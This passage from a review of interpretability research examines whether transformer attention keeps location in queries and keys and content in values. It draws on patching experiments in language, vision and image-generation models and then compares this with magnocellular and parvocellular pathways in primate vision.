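Large language models with RoPE show a similar concentration. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how large each entry of a head's queries and keys was over a whole text, and called an entry massive if it was more than five times the head's average. Massive entries appeared in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and other models with RoPE, from the first layer on and at similar places in different heads. The pattern did not appear in the values, or in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use RoPE.

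The contrast between values and the queries and keys thus varies with the position code. Jin and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison with GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which they describe as the same architecture without and with RoPE. Only GPT-NeoX has the massive entries. But they compared finished models and did not train one model both ways, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did. Jin and colleagues also found that the pattern looks much the same before and after the rotation, so the massive entries come from W_Q and W_K rather than from the rotation itself. Presumably, training adapts these matrices to the rotation that follows.

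Values have no massive entries, but they could still carry the same kind of information as queries and keys. RoPE makes it matter which entries of a query or key hold a feature, but not which entries of a value do, as explained earlier with the matrix M. Training is therefore less likely to concentrate a feature in one entry of a value. A value could contain an equally strong signal spread over many entries, which measuring entries one by one would not detect. The same reasoning would explain why GPT-2's queries and keys have no massive entries either.

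The massive entries lie mostly in the slow pairs, which contain little information about position. Jin and colleagues conclude that these entries hold content. If so, the most conspicuous feature of queries and keys in these models is evidence that they don't mainly carry location.

To find out what the massive entries do, the researchers replaced the largest entry of each query and key with an average while the model was reading the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after the change:

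| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Finding a code hidden in a short text | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Questions about which country a city is in | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Questions about sport | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |

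Jin and colleagues infer that massive entries are crucial for using information in the prompt and matter little for recalling facts learned in training, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would be right about half the time, so scores between 2% and 11% mean that the models mostly failed to give a usable answer. On the same reviews, Llama's perplexity rose to about 80 and its output became highly repetitive. The questions about cities have yes-or-no answers, so Gemma's fall from 99.7% to 76.4% removed almost half of its lead over guessing.

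In a further, more persuasive experiment, the researchers told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. They scored the answers against the original fact. Unmodified models were right about half the time, but accuracy rose clearly above chance when the researchers disturbed the massive entries. General damage would not make a model more accurate, so the entries do seem to help it use what the prompt says.

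As a control, Jin and colleagues replaced up to 20 of the smallest entries, which changed almost nothing. But small entries contribute little to a dot product, whatever information they carry. A better control would alter other entries until the attention scores changed by the same amount. These experiments also left the values unchanged, so they can't show whether content matters more in the queries and keys or in the values.

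### Which vectors best match parts of objects

Image researchers have compared the components more directly, because they need vectors that identify the same part of an object in different photographs. *Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) examined the queries, keys, values and running vectors in different layers of DINO, and favoured the keys for matching parts. *Neural Congealing* (2023) cites later work that reconstructed images from DINO's keys and found that the keys hold a good deal of detail about the original. Both findings would be surprising if keys carried mainly location.

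A newer comparison gives nearly the opposite ranking. Kim and Cho (2025), in *Similarity-Aware Selective State-Space Modeling for Semantic Correspondence*, tested the last layer of DINOv2 on part of SPair-71k, a collection of paired photographs. Each pair shows two objects of the same category, such as two cats, with points marking corresponding parts, such as their ears. The test takes the vector at a marked point in one photograph and finds the patch in the other photograph with the most similar vector. A match counts as correct if its distance from the right point is within a set percentage of the longer side of the box around the object.

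| Vector compared | Correct within 5% | Correct within 10% | Correct within 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running vector | 25.2 | 43.1 | 55.7 |
| Value | 24.4 | 41.8 | 53.6 |
| Query | 18.6 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Key | 15.6 | 30.0 | 41.4 |

Zhang and colleagues compared queries with keys but values with values. This test avoids that weakness by comparing each component only with its own kind, and values still score about 12 points higher than keys at the 10% threshold. So at least in DINOv2, the values' advantage on content doesn't depend on an unequal comparison. It may still depend on the trained network's coordinates, because similarity between vectors depends on the coordinates used.

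The keys still contain a lot of information about parts. A point chosen at random inside a square box would fall within 10% of the box's width from the right place only about 3% of the time, compared with 30% for points chosen using the keys. Some of that accuracy could come from location, since photographers tend to place objects centrally and the right way up.

Kim and Cho's accuracy at matching parts rose from 48.6% with running vectors alone to 50.5% when they added values, and to 50.7% when they also added queries and keys. Queries and keys therefore added almost nothing to what the other vectors already held for this task. The test doesn't measure location, so we can infer little about it from this result.

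Kim and Cho don't explain why their ranking differs from the older one. DINO and DINOv2 were trained differently, and the two comparisons also used different layers and tasks. *NeRF Analogies* (2024) notes earlier findings that deeper features in vision transformers have less positional bias and more semantic information. A ranking from one layer may therefore not hold in another, let alone in another model.

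Training objectives also matter. In *SOCO* (2026), a benchmark for matching corresponding parts and concepts across images, models from the DINO family did particularly well, CLIP did substantially worse, and MAE did poorly. The benchmark doesn't separate queries, keys and values, but these differences suggest that a finding from models trained with one objective may not hold for transformers in general.

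Keys could do badly at matching parts because they carry location. A patch on the left ear of one cat would then match whatever lies in the same part of the other photograph. *INSID3* (2026) found this kind of error in the output features of DINOv3, where similarity depended on both meaning and position. Removing the positional part, without further training, improved matching on SPair-71k. But keys might also do badly because they encode which patches should attend to them, and this can differ between two corresponding ears.

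One could distinguish these explanations by applying the correction from *INSID3* separately to the queries, keys and values of DINOv2. If the keys then match parts as well as the values do, location was the cause. If the keys still match them much less well, they either represent parts less well or represent them in a form that this kind of similarity doesn't capture.

### Heads that pass on position in GPT-2

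The evidence that values can carry location is clearer in language models. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied GPT-2 small, which adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer. They predicted each head's output from its average behaviour towards each word, ignoring word order, and ranked the 144 heads by how far they departed from the prediction. Five of the top seven add information about position to the running vector, four of them in the second layer and one in the third.

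To isolate position from the identity of the word, the researchers took a head's output for each occurrence of a word and subtracted the head's average output for that word. They then ran several regressions on the remainder:

- Smooth functions of the token's position, such as sine waves, explained 90% to 99% of the variance in the five heads.
- GPT-2's own position vectors explained 61% to 67%. In the second-layer heads outside this group, they explained at most 13%.
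- In one head that attends to tokens at widely varying distances, the distance explained 26% and the position vectors 66%. Adding distance to the position vectors explained nothing more.

The researchers don't say in the paper why the second share is so much lower than the first. But the last comparison supports their conclusion that the heads add a tag for absolute position, such as "token 57", and not a measure of distance.

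Adler and colleagues looked at where the five heads attend, because a regression on a head's output can't by itself show how the position got into that output. They found two routes.

Two of the heads, L1H2 and L1H10, attend to ordinary tokens. L1H2 usually attends to the token just before the current one, and L1H10 spreads its attention widely. The vectors of these tokens contain their position vectors, and W_V and W_O pass on a version of these position vectors. In L1H2 the distance to the attended token hardly varies, so a code for distance would be nearly constant. But 67% of the remaining variance follows the position vectors, so the values in this head carry location. The case is weaker for L1H10, because a head that averages over many tokens can also convey position through changes in its attention weights, and the researchers did not measure the two contributions separately.

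The other three heads, L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7, attend mainly to a marker at the start of the text. The position of the attending token affects their output through the attention weight, because the marker's value is the same vector whichever token attends to it. The query contains the token's position vector, which makes the head attend to the marker more or less strongly as the text goes on. GPT-2's position vectors explained between 91% and 99.6% of the variance in this weight.

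If the weight on the marker falls from 0.9 near the start of the text to 0.6 further on, the marker's value contributes two-thirds as much to the output. Later layers can use this difference to determine how far into the text the token is. The weight on the marker alone explained between 23% and 41% of the variance in the three heads' outputs. The weights on nearby tokens, which also shift with position, explained much of the rest.

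The paper's main text describes these three heads as moving the marker's position to the current token, but the more detailed analysis in its appendix rules this out. The heads fit half of Zhang and colleagues' description, since their queries carry location and the value they mainly draw on doesn't. But their outputs carry location rather than identity. A linear probe on those outputs would find position, as it would in L1H2, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the position came from the values.

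GPT-2 already has position in its running vector, so it is unclear why it needs these heads. Adler and colleagues found that the heads write position mostly in new directions. Removing these directions from the five heads' outputs raised the loss by 0.0117, or about 1.2% in perplexity. Removing the same directions from other heads in the second layer raised the loss by only 0.0003, and removing random directions raised it by 0.0011. The effect was largest when the next token was part of a number. The model therefore makes some use of the position information in these new directions but doesn't depend on it heavily.

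The researchers repeated the survey on Gemma 2, which uses RoPE, and found no group of early positional heads. They attribute this to RoPE, which keeps absolute position out of the values. The explanation is plausible, but Gemma 2 also differs from GPT-2 in size and training data. The survey looked for heads that stand out, so it could have missed weaker traces of position in Gemma's values, such as distances that earlier layers have written into the running vector.

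### The comparison that would settle the question

Zhang and colleagues compared location and category in queries, keys and values, but only in one model. Kim and Cho tested the components of DINOv2 for matching parts but not for location. Adler and colleagues traced position in GPT-2 but did not run an equivalent test for identity. Jin and colleagues measured the size of entries, not what they encode. To find out what causes the split, researchers would have to run the same tests on all three components while changing one thing at a time.

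Researchers could train three versions of a small vision transformer on the same photographs: one with added position vectors, one with RoPE and one with no position code. They would train each version separately on several objectives, such as classifying images, learning without labels as DINO does, filling in missing patches and removing noise. To check whether the architecture matters, they could also train a convolutional network with attention layers, like Stable Diffusion, to remove noise from the same photographs. Each combination would need several runs from different random starting values. The photographs should show each category equally often in every part of the frame, so that a probe can't predict location from category or the reverse.

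In every head, the same kind of linear probe would then be used to predict location and category from the query, the key, the value and the running vector. The running vector is needed as a baseline, because a value that contains little information about location is evidence of a split only if the running vector contained more. In models with RoPE, the researchers would have to probe queries and keys before the rotation.

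A probe can find information that the head doesn't use, so the researchers could also divide the running vector into a position part p and a content part c, as the Harvard team did. The Harvard team did this only for the query-key circuit, but the division works equally well for the value-output circuit, where the researchers would compare the sizes of pW_V W_O and cW_V W_O. Given Adler and colleagues' results, the researchers would also need to check how much position enters through the attention weights.

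If the split is a general result of training, values should retain a smaller share of the available location information than queries and keys do, and a larger share of the available category information, in nearly every combination. If it comes from the position code, the difference should change when the code changes and the objective stays the same. If it comes from training to remove noise, it should appear in models trained that way with any position code. If it comes from Stable Diffusion's architecture, it should appear only in the convolutional network. These causes could also act together. Changing RoPE to PoPE altered how language models used their queries and keys, and supervised and self-supervised vision transformers differed in how they matched content with position.

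## Whether models use the split, tested by changing queries, keys and values

A network can hold information in a vector without using it. In the earlier example, the head's keys contained place, but its scores depended only on the cat numbers. To test whether a model uses what its keys contain, researchers change a query, key or value while the model runs and observe how its answer changes.

These experiments show that some heads use location and identity in different components, but not always in the arrangement Zhang and colleagues proposed. Within the same model, some heads match by location and pass on identity, while others do the reverse.

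*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) explains the advantage of altering the vectors over using probes. The network itself decodes the altered vectors to produce its answer, so a change in the answer shows that the altered information matters for the task.

### Replacing one vector at a time

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. *HydraHead* (2026) describes a common version in which researchers run the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one, edited slightly to change the right answer. They then repeat the clean run, replacing one vector with its counterpart from the corrupted run, and measure the change in the logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If the right answer's score falls much closer to or below those of other answers, the model relied on information in the original vector.

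In the earlier example, patch A shows a cat on the left, B a car on the left and C a cat on the right. In a head that matches patches by place and passes on their category, the output for A is (0.53, 0.47), an almost even mixture of cat and car. If we replace A's query with C's, the weights on A, B and C become 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the output becomes (0.89, 0.11). Using B's query instead changes nothing, even though B shows a car, so the head uses the place in the query and not the category. If we keep A's query but replace B's value with C's, the weights stay the same and the output becomes (1, 0), all cat.

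Queries affect the output only through the attention weights, so the fact that changing a query redirects attention is not evidence of specialisation. The evidence comes from which differences between the two inputs matter. For example, C's query changed the output, but B's did not.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) replaced only the queries in Llama-70B, a language model from Meta. They asked the model to find the fruit in a list and saved the queries of selected heads at the last token. They then asked it to find the vehicle in another list, first with its own queries and then with the saved ones. With the saved queries, the heads' attention moved from the vehicle to a fruit in the second list, and the model preferred that fruit to the other items in about 86% of cases.

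The two lists shared no items, so the queries must have carried the category and not a particular fruit. The fruit's location is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers averaged each query over prompts with the fruit in different places and saved it before applying RoPE's rotation. The same heads worked almost as well for professions (84%) but hardly at all for rhymes (4%).

The result also depended on whether the question came before or after the list. When it came first, replacing the queries had much less effect. The model could then work out whether each item matched as it processed the list, and store the answer in that item's vector. So the same model can put the relevant information in different components for essentially the same task.

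Many recent models share keys and values between heads, so changing one key can affect several heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by replacing each head's output before W_O, which isolates the head but doesn't separate the effects of its query, key and value. The paper also uses two controls that apply to patching in general. One takes vectors from a prompt with the same rule but different words, to check whether the effect depends on particular words. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads.

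### How one head feeds another

A key or value can describe a different token from the one it belongs to, because later heads compute their vectors from a running vector that earlier heads have changed. Suppose that head 1 adds information from token i to token j, with weight a. If we leave out normalisation and the other heads, the key that head 2 computes for token j is

(x_j + a x_i W_V1 W_O1)W_K2

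This key contains information about token i as well as token j. The same is true of head 2's query or value when W_Q2 or W_V2 is used in place of W_K2. Elhage and colleagues call the three cases key, query and value composition.

Induction heads rely on key composition. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the key of "Sally" contains the copied word "Aunt", and its value supplies "Sally".

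In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found all three kinds of composition in one circuit of GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On average, the logit of the right name was 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, which makes it about 35 times as likely. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and it kept 87% of this lead when they disabled the rest.

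The main steps are:

- **Key composition:** A head copies "John" into the vector of the next word, "went". At the second "John", an induction head's query matches this key, and the head records that the name is a repeat.
- **Value composition:** Another group of heads, at the final word "to", attends to the second "John". Their values contain this record and bring it to the end of the sentence.
- **Query composition:** The record becomes part of the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Their values supply the name "Mary".

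Wang and colleagues traced these links with path patching, which *HydraHead* describes as restricting a replacement to one computational path. For instance, they could change what one head contributed to another's query without changing that contribution anywhere else.

The record that "John" is a repeat is part of a value at one stage and part of a query at the next. It contains both the name and a signal about where the name first occurred, and the signal had the larger effect. Later researchers who broke the vectors into features concluded that the signal marks whether a name comes before or after "and", rather than its position as such. Patching can show that a model uses "where" information, but it can take further work to find out what kind of place the model represents.

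*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the same circuit in more detail, identifying features that heads use to communicate and redundant paths between heads. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed methods for finding such low-dimensional features. The model writes these features into tokens and later reads them to determine which tokens to attend to.

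### Which features make a query match a key

Patching a whole query moves everything in it, so it doesn't show which part produced the match. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) divided the attention score into smaller parts. They split the running vectors of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a vector as a sum of a few features.

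Write f_m for the features at the attending token, with strengths a_m, and g_n for those at the attended token, with strengths b_n. Apart from normalisation, constant terms and whatever the features fail to capture, the score is

Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_m W_Q W_K^T g_n^T)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can rank the pairs by the size of their contributions. Like the modes discussed earlier, these terms come from the product W_Q W_K^T. But the features need not be at right angles to each other, and they have descriptions based on the texts that activate them.

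In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that found "Sally" combined two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the key side, only inside the query-key circuits of selected heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The values were unchanged, so the new answers must have come from the change in matching.

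A longer name shows several matches contributing at once. When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue" next. Query features for "Mary" matched key features for "the token after Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little, so the two matches were largely independent. A single similarity score between the query and the key would not show this.

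Other heads compared the contents of two tokens. When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, the query carried the colour and the key carried "banana". One group of heads attended more when the two matched, and another attended more when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side changed the answer from yes to no. The same two groups also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

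These cases show that language models use identity, category and even correctness in their queries and keys. They don't show how important location is by comparison, because Kamath and colleagues left positional information for later work. The method explains the scores but not the final weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other tokens.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) extends this approach to the head's output. It describes a head with rules, each linking a pair of features at two positions to an output feature that the pair makes more or less likely. Because these rules cover both matching and delivery, they can show directly whether a head matches by one kind of information and passes on a different kind.

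### Matching by content and by place in one model

The clearest test of whether a model handles location and identity in separate components is in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The study used an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model was asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

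The model has to find the panel with the star and then read its letter. The researchers took vectors from a source run and put them into a target run with a different image and question. They chose each pair so that different kinds of information would lead to different answers. Suppose that the source question is about a heart and the target question is about a star:

- If the patch transfers the request, the model gives the letter in the target's heart.
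- If it transfers the arrangement of shapes, the model gives the target's letter from the panel where the source has a star.
- If it transfers a location that the model has already worked out, the model gives the target's letter from the panel where the source has a heart.

They searched all 1,152 heads in the language part of the model for influential ones, using 200 pairs, and reported results on 500 others. Binding heads find the right panel while the model processes the name of the shape. Relay heads carry the panel's location to the colon just before the answer. Gaze heads then use that location to read the letter.

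| Heads | Vectors replaced | Main result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Queries | The request changes | 81.0% |
| Binding | Image keys | The arrangement of shapes changes | 83.1% |
| Binding | Image values | The answer stays the same | 95.4% |
| Relay | Values | The location changes | 87.5% |
| Gaze | Queries | The location changes | 74.0% |
| Gaze | Image values | The letter changes | 93.7% |

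Gaze heads fit the arrangement that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Their queries carry a location and match image keys by location, and their values carry the content found there. Binding heads reverse this arrangement. Their queries carry the requested shape, their keys carry the shape in each panel, and their values carry location.

The binding heads' values probably distinguish panels by location, as Gandikota and colleagues conclude. Replacing them with values from an image with other shapes and letters left the answer unchanged. That could also mean that these values don't matter, but replacing the complete output of 16 binding heads changed the location in 85.9% of pairs. Since that output is a weighted sum of values, it can identify a panel only if values differ between panels.

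Location thus passes from the values of binding heads through the values of relay heads into the queries of gaze heads. To confirm this link, the researchers changed the location at the binding heads but kept the gaze heads' original queries. The model went back to its original answer in 98.4% of cases.

Binding heads can match letters as well as shapes. When a question has several answers, mostly the same heads connect each letter the model has written to its panel. The researchers gave these heads keys from an image in which the last letter had moved one panel to the right. In 84.2% of cases, the model continued its list from the letter's new position.

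Gandikota and colleagues found heads of all three kinds in versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters. However, they selected heads for their effect on this task, so the results don't show how common either arrangement is. Qwen3-VL also uses a form of RoPE, so engineers built in some of the location information that gaze heads match. The binding heads are harder to explain this way, because RoPE normally doesn't rotate values.

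### Names and roles in a family tree

Qin and colleagues changed keys and values separately in 11 language models. Their prompts stated relationships such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." and then asked, for example, who Beth's mother was.

To remove names from a key or value while keeping the relationships, the researchers replaced it with its average over 100 prompts that had the same relationships but different names. The models still answered well when names were kept only in the keys of the first half of the layers and the values of the second half, but not when they were kept only in the values of the first half and the keys of the second. For the Qwen models, getting this result required placing the boundary two-thirds of the way through the layers instead of halfway.

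The researchers infer that the models look up information in two steps. In earlier layers, a name in the key leads to a value that contains the person's family role. In later layers, a role in the key leads to a value that contains a name. Identity is therefore in the keys in the first step and in the values in the second.

In Gemma 3 27B, about 1% of the keys and values was enough to support the answers. Qin and colleagues then replaced a small set of Alice's values with those of Daisy, a person from another prompt. The model now gave Daisy as Beth's mother but still gave Beth as Alice's daughter. These answers contradict each other, which suggests that the model uses different stored vectors to get from daughter to mother than from mother to daughter.

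Changing the form of the question changed which keys and values mattered, even though the model and the facts stayed the same. Answering yes-or-no questions required names in 143 keys but only 16 values, presumably because the model could compare roles without retrieving a name.

When the researchers swapped the position information of Alice and Beth, the answers hardly changed, so roles in a family are also not locations in the text. The researchers didn't patch queries, so their results show how a model stores names and roles in keys and values, but not what each query contains.

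### Mixing two images in an image generator

Image-editing methods have replaced queries, keys and values since before most of these experiments, though mainly to produce better pictures. In 2023, Cao and colleagues introduced MasaCtrl, a method for changing an object's pose or shape. According to *Cross-Image Attention for Zero-Shot Appearance Transfer* (Alaluf, Garibi and colleagues, 2023), MasaCtrl's main finding was that an object keeps its appearance if the keys and values stay fixed during such an edit.

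Alaluf and colleagues extended the method to two different images in Stable Diffusion. To give a giraffe the appearance of a zebra, they combined queries from the picture they were generating, which started as a copy of the giraffe image, with keys and values from the zebra image:

softmax(Q_giraffe K_zebra^T/√d)V_zebra

The result had the giraffe's shape and the zebra's stripes. This division assigns queries to layout, and keys and values to appearance. Zhang and colleagues similarly assign queries to "where" and values to "what", but they group keys with queries.

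Keys and values have to come from the same image because each key determines when the layer uses the value at the same position. Suppose position 57 shows a leg in the giraffe image and grass in the zebra image. If we took the keys from the giraffe and the values from the zebra, a query for a leg would match the key at position 57 and retrieve grass. If we take both from the zebra, the query can match the key for the zebra's leg and retrieve its stripes. This is true whether keys carry appearance, body part or location.

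The arrangement of queries across the grid can set the layout even if no query contains coordinates, because the output for each query goes to the position that the query came from. If the queries at the bottom of the picture represent legs, legs appear at the bottom, even if none of those queries encodes its position.

The attention maps in the paper suggest that queries and keys match by content. A query from the giraffe's leg attended to the zebra's leg, although the same position in the zebra image showed grass. A purely spatial pathway in Stable Diffusion would not easily explain this. But the maps are selected examples, and Zhang and colleagues, who measured many photographs, found that location dominated on average. The two findings can both be true if queries contain information about both content and location.

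The swap doesn't directly test either division, because Alaluf and colleagues always moved keys and values together and started the new picture from a noisy version of the giraffe image, which also supplied layout. A proper test would try all eight combinations of queries, keys and values from the two images, starting each time from noise unrelated to either image.

In *Q-Align*, Kim, Kweon and colleagues (2025) found that the original swap often matched the wrong regions. In 94 of 180 pairs of images, an object matched the background, the background matched an object, or the wrong parts of an object matched each other. The researchers got more precise matches by comparing queries in one image with queries in the other. In one example, a query from the tip of a roof ornament matched the same tip on another building, whereas comparing the query with keys spread the match over the building's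 body.

This kind of comparison was missing from the work of Zhang and colleagues. It supports the suspicion that comparing queries with keys can hide information about content in the queries. But the published maps show only a few examples, and the researchers didn't score the queries for location.

They then used these matches to move each key and value in the appearance image to the position of the most similar query in the layout image. GPT-4o mini's ratings rose slightly, from 4.19 to 4.30 out of 5 for appearance and from 4.21 to 4.31 for structure. The reason is unclear, because the order of key-value pairs doesn't affect attention's output. Any gain must come from side effects of the move, such as averaging pairs that land on the same position.

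### How patching can mislead

Patching can create combinations of vectors that never occur in normal use. Alaluf and colleagues attributed artefacts in their images to the mismatch between queries from one image and keys and values from another. Because some queries matched keys all over the other image, the researchers sharpened the attention weights. A patched model may therefore fail because the combination of vectors is unfamiliar, rather than because it has lost a particular piece of information.

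The best evidence that an intervention did more than damage the model is a specific new answer that was predicted in advance. A damaged model might give any wrong letter, but it would be unlikely to give the letter in the predicted panel 74% of the time. The false memory reported by Qin and colleagues is convincing for the same reason. Jin and colleagues' experiments with massive entries were harder to interpret because many of them showed only that performance fell.

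Other heads can also compensate for a change. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main name mover heads in GPT-2, the correct name's lead fell by only about 5%, because backup heads took over. Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of Claude's heads to affect its answers. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many.

A patch with no effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because other components may compensate for it. When Gandikota and colleagues prevented gaze heads from reading the image, the model still gave the right answer in 88.2% of cases. Information about the letter had also reached the tokens between the shape's name and the colon. When the researchers blocked both routes, only 2.6% of answers were still right. To account for compensation, Sen Sharma and colleagues searched for sets of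 heads to patch together. Such a search can show that a set is sufficient, but not that the model normally depends on it.

Patching only part of a vector can also make a network seem to use information that it ignores. Suppose a network computes vectors with two entries. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for cars, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but would change the output if it were not. If a researcher replaces the car's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the cat's, the car's vector changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second entry is no longer 0. The direction then seems to carry the category information that the network uses, although the network uses neither entry to tell cats from cars.

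Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 to distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of a vector that has a chosen effect when replaced. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the objection would also rule out explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the critics' examples resulted from how they had trained and tested the method.

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) used this method on vision transformers trained to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In the early layers of a CLIP model, replacing an object's shape without disturbing its colour, or the reverse, changed the model's judgement as predicted. They then inserted new vectors into the same parts. Sums of real colour or shape vectors worked well, but random vectors did not, so the model did not respond to just any change in those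 parts.

That study is good evidence that a transformer can use two visual properties separately. But Lepori and colleagues changed the running vector, from which the network computes queries, keys and values, so the study doesn't show which of the three used shape or colour. Replacing a complete query, key or value doesn't require finding a direction, but it transfers everything the vector contains.

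Labels for heads can also be too general. A head's behaviour on a broad range of texts can differ greatly from its behaviour on one dataset, according to the description of the tool HeadVis in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. "Gaze head" and "name mover head" therefore describe what a head does on particular tasks.

### What a double dissociation would require

A double dissociation would be stronger evidence than any single patch. Neuropsychologists use the term when damage to one brain area impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. In attention, this would mean that removing location information from the queries and keys impairs a spatial task but not recognition, while removing identity information from the values impairs recognition but not the spatial task.

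Disabling all of a head's keys or values can't show whether a model uses the split. If all keys are the same, the attention weights become equal and the head outputs the average of the values. If all values are the same, the weights no longer affect the output. Either change can ruin both tasks, whatever kind of information the vectors held.

To test whether a model uses the split, researchers would have to remove one kind of information from either the queries and keys or the values. If they divide the running vector into a mean μ, a position part p and a content part c, they could remove position from the queries and keys by computing them from μ + c, and still compute the values from the full vector. In models with RoPE, they would also have to remove the rotation or hold it constant. They could remove category from the values by averaging over objects, as Qin and colleagues averaged over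 names.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Location in a query or key affects only which values the head mixes, so a question such as "Where is the cat?" requires some route by which location reaches the output. If the model answers it with heads like the binding heads in Qwen3-VL, and answers "What is on the left?" with heads like the gaze heads, one would expect this pattern:

| Information removed | "What is on the left?" | "Where is the cat?" |
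|---|---|---|
| Location from queries and keys | Impaired | Spared |
| Identity from values | Impaired | Spared |
| Identity from queries and keys | Spared | Impaired |
| Location from values | Spared | Impaired |

This would be a double dissociation between two kinds of lookup, each using queries, keys and values. It would be evidence against the idea that queries and keys form a "where" pathway and values form a "what" pathway, because removing location from the queries and keys would impair recognition but not the spatial task.

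Image generation offers a fairer test of those two pathways, because the position of each output already determines where it appears in the image. Researchers could measure layout and appearance separately after removing location from the queries and keys, and again after removing identity from the values. Both changes should disturb the layer's output by the same amount, so that differences in the results don't just reflect a larger disturbance. The tasks should be about equally hard for the intact model, and other heads' attention should stay frozen to limit how much they can compensate. None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions.

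## Specialised pathways in biological vision

Lesion studies in monkeys found a double dissociation. Damage to the parietal cortex, towards the top of the brain, impaired a task that depended on location, while damage to the temporal cortex, lower down at the side, impaired one that depended on recognising objects. The "what" and "where" labels come from this research. Zhang and colleagues borrowed them when they proposed that transformer attention contains similar pathways, but experiments on transformer attention have not yet shown a double dissociation of this kind.

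Vision researchers also distinguish magnocellular and parvocellular pathways, which start earlier, in the retina. These pathways differ in their sensitivity to contrast, colour and detail, so they don't correspond neatly to the division between location and identity.

### Magnocellular and parvocellular cells

Ganglion cells carry signals out of the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay on the way to the cortex. *Using perceptual tasks to selectively measure magnocellular and parvocellular performance* (Edwards, Goodhew and Badcock, 2021) describes how the LGN's layers contain different types of cell. The two lower layers contain large magnocellular cells, which make up about 10% of the total. The four upper layers contain smaller parvocellular cells, which make up about 80%. Most of the remaining cells are koniocellular and lie between these layers.

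Parvocellular cells respond to differences between red and green, while magnocellular cells respond mainly to brightness. *Color responses of the human lateral geniculate nucleus* notes that damage to the parvocellular layers greatly reduces colour sensitivity, and that a sparse group of other neurons carries blue-yellow signals.

Magnocellular cells detect fainter contrast than parvocellular cells, but resolve less detail. In recordings by Kaplan and Shapley, magnocellular cells fired five times per second at 1.2% contrast, while parvocellular cells needed 9.1%. When the same researchers showed cells finer and finer stripes, 59 parvocellular cells stopped responding at an average of 8.0 cycles of light and dark per degree of visual angle. The average was 5.7 for 20 magnocellular cells with sustained responses and 2.5 for seven with brief ones.

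These are averages, and the two populations overlap a great deal. Some researchers doubt that the pathways differ in function at all once a pattern has enough contrast to be visible. Edwards and colleagues take a middle position. They think most patterns drive both kinds of cell, but the finest details and the coarsest, faintest patterns each mainly drive one kind. They also warn that the largest studies recorded from only a few hundred cells, all in animals, whereas a human LGN has about two million neurons.

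The pathways stay separate as far as the primary visual cortex (V1), where they end in different parts of layer 4. After that, their signals begin to mix. *Chromatic micromaps in primary visual cortex* describes individual cells in the parvocellular part of layer 4 that send branches to both blobs and interblobs. These two sets of regions differ in how strongly they stain for a metabolic enzyme, and earlier researchers had linked them to separate functions. Parvocellular signals also serve both colour and fine detail, depending on the pattern in view.

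Further on, the dorsal stream, which leads to the parietal cortex, gets most of its input from magnocellular cells. The ventral stream, which leads to the temporal cortex, gets most of its input from parvocellular cells. But there is substantial crosstalk, and the difference in input doesn't by itself make one stream spatial. A cell in either pathway responds only to light from its own small part of the scene, so both pathways carry information about location.

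### The lesion evidence for two streams

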